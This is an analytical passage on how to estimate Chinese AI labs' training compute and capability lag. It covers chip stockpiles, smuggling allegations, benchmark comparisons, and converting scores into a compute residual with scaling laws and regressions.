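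ChinaTalk therefore assigned a range to each known project, added a multiplier for projects nobody has found, and ran a simulation. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A simulation like this shows how the author's assumptions combine but can't correct a wrong one, and the multiplier for undiscovered projects is close to a guess.

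ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. This objection seems weak, because the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and a lab has to move its data there only once. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had used GB300s, among the fastest Blackwells, in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that Moonshot had also acquired servers containing them. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

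### Chinese-made chips

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. ChinaTalk counted about 600,000 of its Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs, which together equal roughly 700,000 H100e. The other 200,000 H100e comes from smaller suppliers, of which Alibaba's chip unit is probably the largest. The stock has since grown. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which would put Huawei's chips alone at about 890,000 H100e.

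*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make four times as many. Nvidia's chips will also be much faster, so its total compute output will be roughly 25 times Huawei's. Huawei's main constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects that constraint to ease by 2028 as China produces more of this memory.

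Peak speeds also overstate how well Huawei's Ascend chips perform in training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one GB300 generates text about as fast as three to five Ascends, but does the work of eight to ten in training, which requires constant communication across the cluster.

Large training runs on Chinese chips are nevertheless possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 48 billion active parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its final run took about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in the same range as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cunningham calculated that such a cluster would need about 33 days, which makes Meituan's account plausible, though the company didn't publish the actual duration or utilization.

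Reports of huge data centers need more care. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a claim that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e running on 170 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site with the same compute per megawatt would hold about 480,000 H100e, more than half of the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. The part of Z.ai's site now running must be far smaller, since James describes clusters of around 10,000 chips.

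Electrical capacity is also a poor guide to the whole country's compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centers at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That is 43% of the American figure, but any count of AI chips would give a much lower ratio, because many data centers hold ordinary servers.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

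Horinger is one of the few Chinese sites where outsiders have estimated the compute in detail. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and measured the cooling equipment on each roof to work out how much heat the building can shed and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They excluded one zone with too little cooling for AI chips. Then they used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the remaining buildings.

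The researchers estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation at Horinger in November 2026, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Their search of China found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, which implies about 1.1 million H100e. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made AI chips combined.

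The gap will probably remain for some time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100e at the site by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

But even Horinger is large compared with the final training runs of Chinese models. Running at 30% of its 16-bit peak for 90 days, it could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least six times the highest estimate for Kimi K3. China has few sites this large, though, and Huawei's site has many users. Even a lab that had all of Horinger for three months could do only one run of that size at a time, while a lab with Colossus 2 could do a dozen.

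### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek never claimed that these were all the chips it had, though many readers in January 2025 assumed so. In a television interview that month, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said without giving evidence that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, and that it couldn't discuss them because of export controls.

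About a week later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips too, but they believed about 10,000 were H800s, 10,000 were H100s, and most of the rest were H20s. All of these belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is probably how "50,000 Hoppers" became "50,000 H100s" as the number spread. If the remaining 30,000 were all H20s, the total was about 24,500 H100e, half of Wang's figure. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which also used them for trading.

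Most of this stock could have been acquired legally. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, and 10,000 H800s would be less than a tenth of those sold to China while such sales were legal. The H100s are harder to explain, since the United States never allowed their sale to China.

Later accusations concern Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to the article, smugglers installed servers in countries where the chips were legal, then took them apart and carried the pieces into China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* reports Nvidia's response that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea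 "seems far-fetched". Nvidia was commenting on the smuggling method and did not say that DeepSeek had no Blackwells.

The American official who repeated the accusation to Reuters in February 2026 said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

In November, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A developer starts a model by filling it with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of the originals. The researchers tried trillions of starting patterns to find one that matched the released weights. DeepSeek V3 matched the Hopper generation, while both V4 models and Kimi K3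 matched Blackwell. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The matches are far too strong to be chance. Among so many combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 standard deviations, but the best evidence for each Blackwell model reached at least 49. The matches show that someone created the initial weights on a Blackwell, so the training probably happened on Blackwells too. They don't show where the chips were or whether DeepSeek obtained them illegally.

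Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. It calculated this from the model's size and training text, so the figure can't be used to check V4's compute. DeepSeek didn't need Blackwells to reach that amount, since the 20,000 H800s and H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate could have completed a run of nearly 8 million H800 hours in 17 days. Blackwells would have made the work faster and left the older chips free for other uses.

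DeepSeek also has Huawei chips. Cunningham cites a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 Blackwells. Cunningham thinks they could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but finds no evidence that V4 was pre-trained on them.

### The ceiling on a training run

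A count of chips gives a ceiling on the compute that a lab could have used. Taking Wang's claim at face value, and assuming that DeepSeek ran all 50,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% of their 16-bit peak:

50,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.30 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 35 times V3's reported training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 520 trillion tokens to use that much compute. It trained V4 on about 33 trillion.

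| Assumed chips | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of V3's run | Tokens V3 would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek's paper) | 2,048 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 21 trillion |
| About 50,000 mixed Hoppers (Patel and colleagues) | about 24,500 | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 17 | 250 trillion |
| 50,000 H100s (Wang) | 50,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 35 | 520 trillion |

The large stockpiles therefore give little reason to doubt DeepSeek's account of V3, since a lab that owns 50,000 chips can still train a model on 2,048 of them. The compute ceiling would be more useful for a model with unpublished weights, because there would be no token count to compare it with. Even then, the ceiling would not hold if the lab had also rented uncounted chips.

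If DeepSeek had much more compute than it described, most of it probably went to experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left its reinforcement learning compute out of the R1 paper because the figure would have revealed more chips than it had publicly implied. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which its 2,048-chip cluster could have done in three days. The suspicion was therefore wrong about R1's final training, but the 147,000 chip-hours don't include the failed attempts before it.

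A lab can keep many chips busy generating data while adding little to its FLOP total, because generation takes far more chip time per FLOP than training does. Suppose DeepSeek had V3 write a trillion tokens of training text. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this would take 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 2% of V3's training compute. If the chips ran at 2% of their 8-bit peak, which is in line with DeepSeek's figures for R1, the job would take about 510,000 chip-hours, or 18% of the chip time used to train V3.

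### Research compute and final runs

The best evidence on how labs divide their compute comes from the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, which have also published most of their models. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, estimated the FLOP for each model, and converted those estimates to dollars using likely utilization rates and chip rents.

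| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs were a minority of research spending at all three companies, but the precise shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, a video model whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a tenfold range. Without Hailuo, the share falls to 12.2%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a carefully planned final run.

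If copying lets a follower run fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of its budget than of the leader's. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to test it. Both followers still spent several times as much on the rest of their research as on final runs, so they still needed to experiment despite copying.

If DeepSeek divided its compute as MiniMax and Z.ai did, the 2.9 million chip-hours behind V3 and R1 would imply 13 to 24 million chip-hours of research in total. The mixed stock of 24,500 H100e could supply about 215 million hours in a year. Most of those chips may have been idle or used for trading and serving users, or DeepSeek may have done far more research per final run than the other two. Patel and colleagues may also have overestimated the stock, or many of the H20s may have arrived late. Because of these uncertainties,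 the chip count can't give a good estimate of DeepSeek's research compute.

National totals are an even looser guide to any one lab's compute. One company leases about a fifth of China's data-center capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and ByteDance's chatbot alone serves 345 million people a month. American labs also have only part of their country's compute, since frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

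Where spending figures are available, they are a better basis for comparing labs. OpenAI's research budget in the table is 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch guessed that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much over time, though it expected the American building boom to widen it. DeepSeek and ByteDance have published no comparable accounts, but both probably have much more compute than the two publicly listed companies.

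### How extra compute shrinks the residual

When analysts estimate a follower's compute from its chips, any source of compute they miss makes the true residual proportionally smaller than their estimate. Extra chips hardly change the estimate of training compute for a model with open weights, but they matter when comparing whole research programs.

The estimated compute gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI depends heavily on how many chips DeepSeek is assumed to have. At $2 a chip-hour, OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 would rent about 285,000 H100s for a full year. An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek had only the 2,048 chips in its paper would think it had kept pace with OpenAI using 140 times less compute. The gap is about 12-fold with the mixed stock that Patel and colleagues describe, and 6-fold with Wang's 50,000 H100s. Both figures are minimums for those stocks, because High-Flyer's trading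 and DeepSeek's users took up some of the chips.

What a lab can do with its compute depends on the kind of chips it has as well as the number. Smuggled or rented Blackwells are fast enough for any workload, including a larger final training run. H20s and Huawei's chips are weaker at pre-training, but they can generate synthetic data, produce the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and serve customers. Using them for these jobs frees a lab's best chips for training and experiments. A lab that gained 10,000 H20s would add only 1,500 H100e to its official total, but might run considerably more reinforcement learning.

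Research compute can also explain why an accurate training total is low. Suppose a lab uses a lot of compute on experiments and finds a way to halve the compute its final run needs. Its residual on training compute is then 2, and the saving is real. But the residual leaves out the compute used for the experiments, so an analyst who knew only the size of the final run might attribute the saving to copying.

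## Measuring what the follower model can do

To calculate a residual, an analyst also has to decide how capable the follower is, and the answer depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks that Z.ai published when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On CyberGym, which tests finding known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An analyst who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that Z.ai had caught up, so the choice between these two tests could decide whether there is a residual to explain.

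### Putting different tests on one scale

Combining many tests makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but models rarely take the same tests. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once every new model does well on them, and nobody goes back to run old models on all the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability score, gets around this with a statistical model from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

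expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how fast scores rise with capability, and it is lower for tests that mix easy and hard questions.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The formula then rates the hard test one unit more difficult than the easy one. Model B took only the hard test and scored 73%, so it is one unit more capable than A. Because A's scores link the two tests, the formula can also predict that B would score 88% on the easy test. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, leaving out models with three or fewer results.

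The fit gives only the distances between models, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's published scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in mid-2024, scores 130. A model that scores 165 isn't 10% better than GPT-5 in any useful sense.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The ECI of a specialized model therefore depends partly on which tests people ran on it.

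### From a score gap to a lag in months

To convert scores into time, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on November 18, so American models had passed K2.6's level by mid-November, five months before its release. Epoch AI repeats this comparison for every day and averages the results.

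From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this figure and the previous one don't together show that China is catching up, because Epoch used a more generous rule for this one. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier figure for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the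 lag had grown slightly.

The average gap in 2026 was 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to four, six or more than eight months, depending on the rule for deciding when two models are equally capable.

A lag also grows every day until the follower releases something new. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, though its score had not changed. Raschka measures the lag from the day a developer publishes the weights, which can be later than the launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 11 days before the date it had set for releasing the weights, so K3's lag of 95 days would be about 84 if measured from the launch.

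### Lags by subject

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found that its lag grew with task length, from four months on narrow cyber tasks to seven months on long simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a six-month lag, and similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, which implies a four-month lag.

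| Measured by | Follower | Scope | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | ECI, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall, at release in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity, at release in June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
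| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

Analysts also disagree about the trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). It finds that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings could be right, because open models can match the first model of an era faster than before while falling further behind the current leader.

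### Kimi before and after the index changed

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the scores in a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. It revises the tests often, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in June, but 60 on the next version of the index.

On that version, 4.1, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in July 2026 with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, which had harder tests, it reported lower scores of 44 for K3, 50 for Fable 5 and 47 for Sol. K3's gap to Fable 5 had doubled from three points to six, though neither company had released a new version of its model.

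Artificial Analysis changed the index again in late October. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 has nine evaluations. The company dropped three from the previous version, including one on scientific coding. It added FrontierCode 2.0, in which models modify real open-source software, and a set of scientific tasks done on the command line. It also replaced two of the remaining tests with harder selections of questions.

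On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), a Chinese-language column by 祁 (2026), reports that K3.1 Pro ranked 12th, down from fourth on the previous version. 祁 attributes the fall to the new tests, which he says include more non-public ones, and thinks they reveal a gap that older benchmarks missed. But newer American models had also joined the list, so the change in rank overstates the effect of the tests. The column doesn't give K3.1 Pro's earlier score, which would allow a cleaner comparison.

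The new index is not necessarily more neutral than the old one. Cloutier and colleagues point out that people design a benchmark to separate the best models of its time. When most models do well on a test, its scores no longer reflect real differences between them, and its replacement will usually emphasize tasks on which the leader is ahead. Converting the 18-point gap to months also requires knowing when American models would first have scored 47 on the same version. Raschka's 93 days come from a separate Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro has 337 points and Fable 5.2 has 368.

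### Tests that developers can prepare for

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. A developer can also target a benchmark without seeing the answers, by training on similar tasks or keeping whichever changes raise the score. If contamination or targeting raises followers' scores more than leaders' scores, the followers' lags look too short and their residuals too large.

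DeepSeek V4 Pro provides the most detailed public evidence. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 on benchmarks it had committed to in advance and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Two of those benchmarks, PortBench and a semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, were held-out tests, meaning developers had no public copy of the questions to train on.

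| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (research problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

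V4 was 16 and 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the two held-out tests, and within five points on the first three rows. Contamination or targeting could explain that pattern, but so could the difficulty of the tests. The held-out tests are harder, and no model can beat a 90% score on GPQA-Diamond by more than 10 points. The gap is also wide on the cybersecurity test, although CAISI drew its challenges from an existing platform.

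*how far behind are open models* finds a similar split across 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score, usually at intervals of five percentage points. By mid-2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Some errors on private tests exaggerate the gap instead. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in the private benchmark FrontierMath, and this access may have raised its models' scores.

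Chinese models don't always score far behind on private tests. Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against Fable 5's 1574. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business software tasks. K3.1 Pro has had less outside testing. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, listed no evaluation of it in early December 2026.

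### Computation at answer time

A reasoning model can improve its answers by writing more text before it responds, which takes compute that the training total doesn't include. If a follower's model uses much more of this compute than the models in the comparison, its score partly reflects the uncounted compute, and the residual is too large. If the leader's model uses more, the residual is too small.

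K3's result on AA-Briefcase is a likely example of the first case. Artificial Analysis found that the model averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. The effort setting also affects K3's score on the company's general index. In a chart that Willison describes, K3 scores about 50 or less at low effort, compared with 57 at maximum effort in July. The difference, about seven points or more, is over twice K3's gap to Fable 5 at the time.

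Evaluators set different limits on how much a reasoning model can write. Artificial Analysis lets each model write as much as its developer allows. CAISI instead limits the total to the equivalent of one million tokens for PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A common limit makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it can penalize models that need long answers. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and that the token limit is one likely reason.

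An analyst cannot tell from either approach what capability a model gained from its training compute. It would help to test each model at several effort levels, report the computation used per answer beside each score, and compare the resulting curves.

### Strength in coding

Followers can concentrate on a few valuable skills, and coding is the obvious choice because programs are easy to check and customers pay for them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when the evaluator Arena tested front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's ability to attack software and networks and found it well behind.

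*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap between K3 and the best American models. K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

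A narrow strength inflates the residual if the tests focus on it and shrinks the residual if they leave it out. Many indexes weight coding heavily. It makes up a quarter of version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and scientific tasks on the command line make up another 15%. K3.1 Pro still scored far below Fable 5.2 on that version, so the heavy weight on coding in general did not close the gap. Skill at building web pages may not carry over to the longer, harder software tasks that the index now uses.

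### Models that leaders have not released

Lag estimates usually compare publicly available models. If an American lab had a better model months before releasing it, the follower was further behind than the published figure suggests. Epoch AI and Raschka both give this warning about their estimates.

The measured lag can depend a lot on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. Epoch's data lists OpenAI's o3 as announced on December 20, 2024 and released on April 16, 2025. In December 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3's score on the ECI, so the lag was at least eight months from the release or a year from the announcement. The longer figure is less certain because the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

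Public versions of a model can also perform worse than the same model without safeguards, because they refuse some requests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their cyber tests. Testing the public versions instead would have made K3 look closer to the frontier.

Secret models affect the lag more than the residual. They change the date when the leader reached a given capability, but not the follower's score or training compute. An analyst can therefore calculate a residual by comparing the follower with released models of known compute, without knowing what the leaders have kept secret.

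## From a scaling law to a residual

To turn a compute estimate and a benchmark score into a residual, an analyst needs a curve that relates compute to score. The best-known scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Predicting benchmark scores requires a different curve, which researchers fit to the results of hundreds of models.

### The loss formula

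L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is lower for better models. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 with more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

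L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The first term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 16% for the right token. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and doubling the model's size cuts this term by 21%. The third is the loss from having too little text, and doubling the text cuts it by 22%.

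Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Under the corrected formula, loss for a given budget is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by about a third.

### Why loss does not give a benchmark score

A model's loss measures how well it predicts text, but doesn't determine how many exam questions it gets right. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or fell as the loss improved.

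The training data explains much of the difference between models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models, changing one part of the training at a time. The relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on test answers shifted substantially when they changed the data, but hardly at all when they changed the architecture, even from a transformer, the standard design, to Mamba, a very different one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on the same result, treating equal loss as equal capability only when the training data is the same.

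Two labs' losses on their own data are not comparable, and Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights but not their training text. Testing both models on a common text doesn't fully solve the problem, because Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the common text could reverse which training data looked better.

A developer is in a better position to predict its own next model than an outsider is. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law in training FLOP when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. An outsider comparing DeepSeek with Meta can't control the ratio or the data, and has to use scores from models that many developers trained in different ways.

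### A regression on 809 models

The most useful attempt is the one by Mertens and colleagues, who skip the loss and predict the score directly:

log-odds of score = constant + slope × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model residual

The period effect measures improvements that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better or worse one company's models do on average than their compute and date predict. The model residual is what remains for the individual model. The test is MMLU-Pro, with scores corrected so that random guessing counts as zero.

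The 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many are modified versions of the same base models, so the data contains far fewer than 809 independent training runs. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample, and developer effects explain about 14%. A residual of 47% is specific to individual models. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024.

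Compute matters much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. The best corrected score rose from 30.2% in their first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in their last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). That is an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, compared with the 2.9 predicted from the extra compute alone.

The website LifeArchitect.ai roughly estimates GPT-4.5's compute at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 11 times what OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs in 2024 would have bought. If GPT-4.5 had used only that smaller amount, the extra compute would still predict a rise of 2.1, so the finding would hold even if this estimate were much too high.

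### Converting a score into a multiple of compute

Suppose that a follower's compute predicts a score of 60% and its model scores 70%. The conversion takes three steps:

1. The log-odds of 60% are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and those of 70% are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.
2. The gap is 0.44.
3. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, so the residual is 10^(0.44/0.79), or about 3.6.

The answer depends heavily on the slope. Mertens and colleagues report it to two decimal places, but their estimate is less precise than that. When they split major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for models below the median and 0.47 for those above it.

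| Slope used | Models it comes from | Residual for 70% against a predicted 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | Major developers, smaller models | 2.5 |
| 0.79 | All 809 models | 3.6 |
| 0.47 | Major developers, larger models | 8.8 |

The last row is arguably the most relevant for a model near the frontier, and its residual is more than twice the standard figure. An analyst who wanted to make a follower look suspicious could just choose that slope.

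The residual also depends on whether the prediction includes the developer effect. If it does, the residual compares a model with its own developer's average. Otherwise, it compares the model with the regression's baseline group of small developers outside the major companies. That group is weaker than the "typical developer" in the definition of a residual, so almost any large company looks efficient by comparison.

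### How large a residual is unusual

A residual of 3.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how much models normally vary. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from ten major developers. If the spread is symmetric, each of those percentiles is about 6.4 times away from the median, because 6.4 × 6.4 ≈ 41.

By that standard, a 3.6-fold residual is ordinary. If the spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in five would do at least that well. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold, or nearly 14 times either side of the middle. A large residual on a maths benchmark may therefore be less unusual than a smaller one on MMLU-Pro.

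Some of this variation is probably error in the compute estimates. It still matters when evaluating an accusation against a follower, because the follower's estimate can contain the same kind of error.

### DeepSeek's place in the regression

DeepSeek's developer effect is the smallest of the ten major developers'. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers in the baseline group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Their coefficients imply ratios of about 5 for Meta and 10 for OpenAI, and they report 60.5 for Microsoft.

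That is hard to reconcile with the surprise over V3, partly because of how the regression counts compute. Mertens and colleagues list V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which matches the standard formula applied to V3's total parameters. Using only its active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 18 times less.

The correction greatly changes V3's residual. The regression's published coefficients predict the score of an average DeepSeek model with any amount of compute. V3's corrected score was 73.2%.

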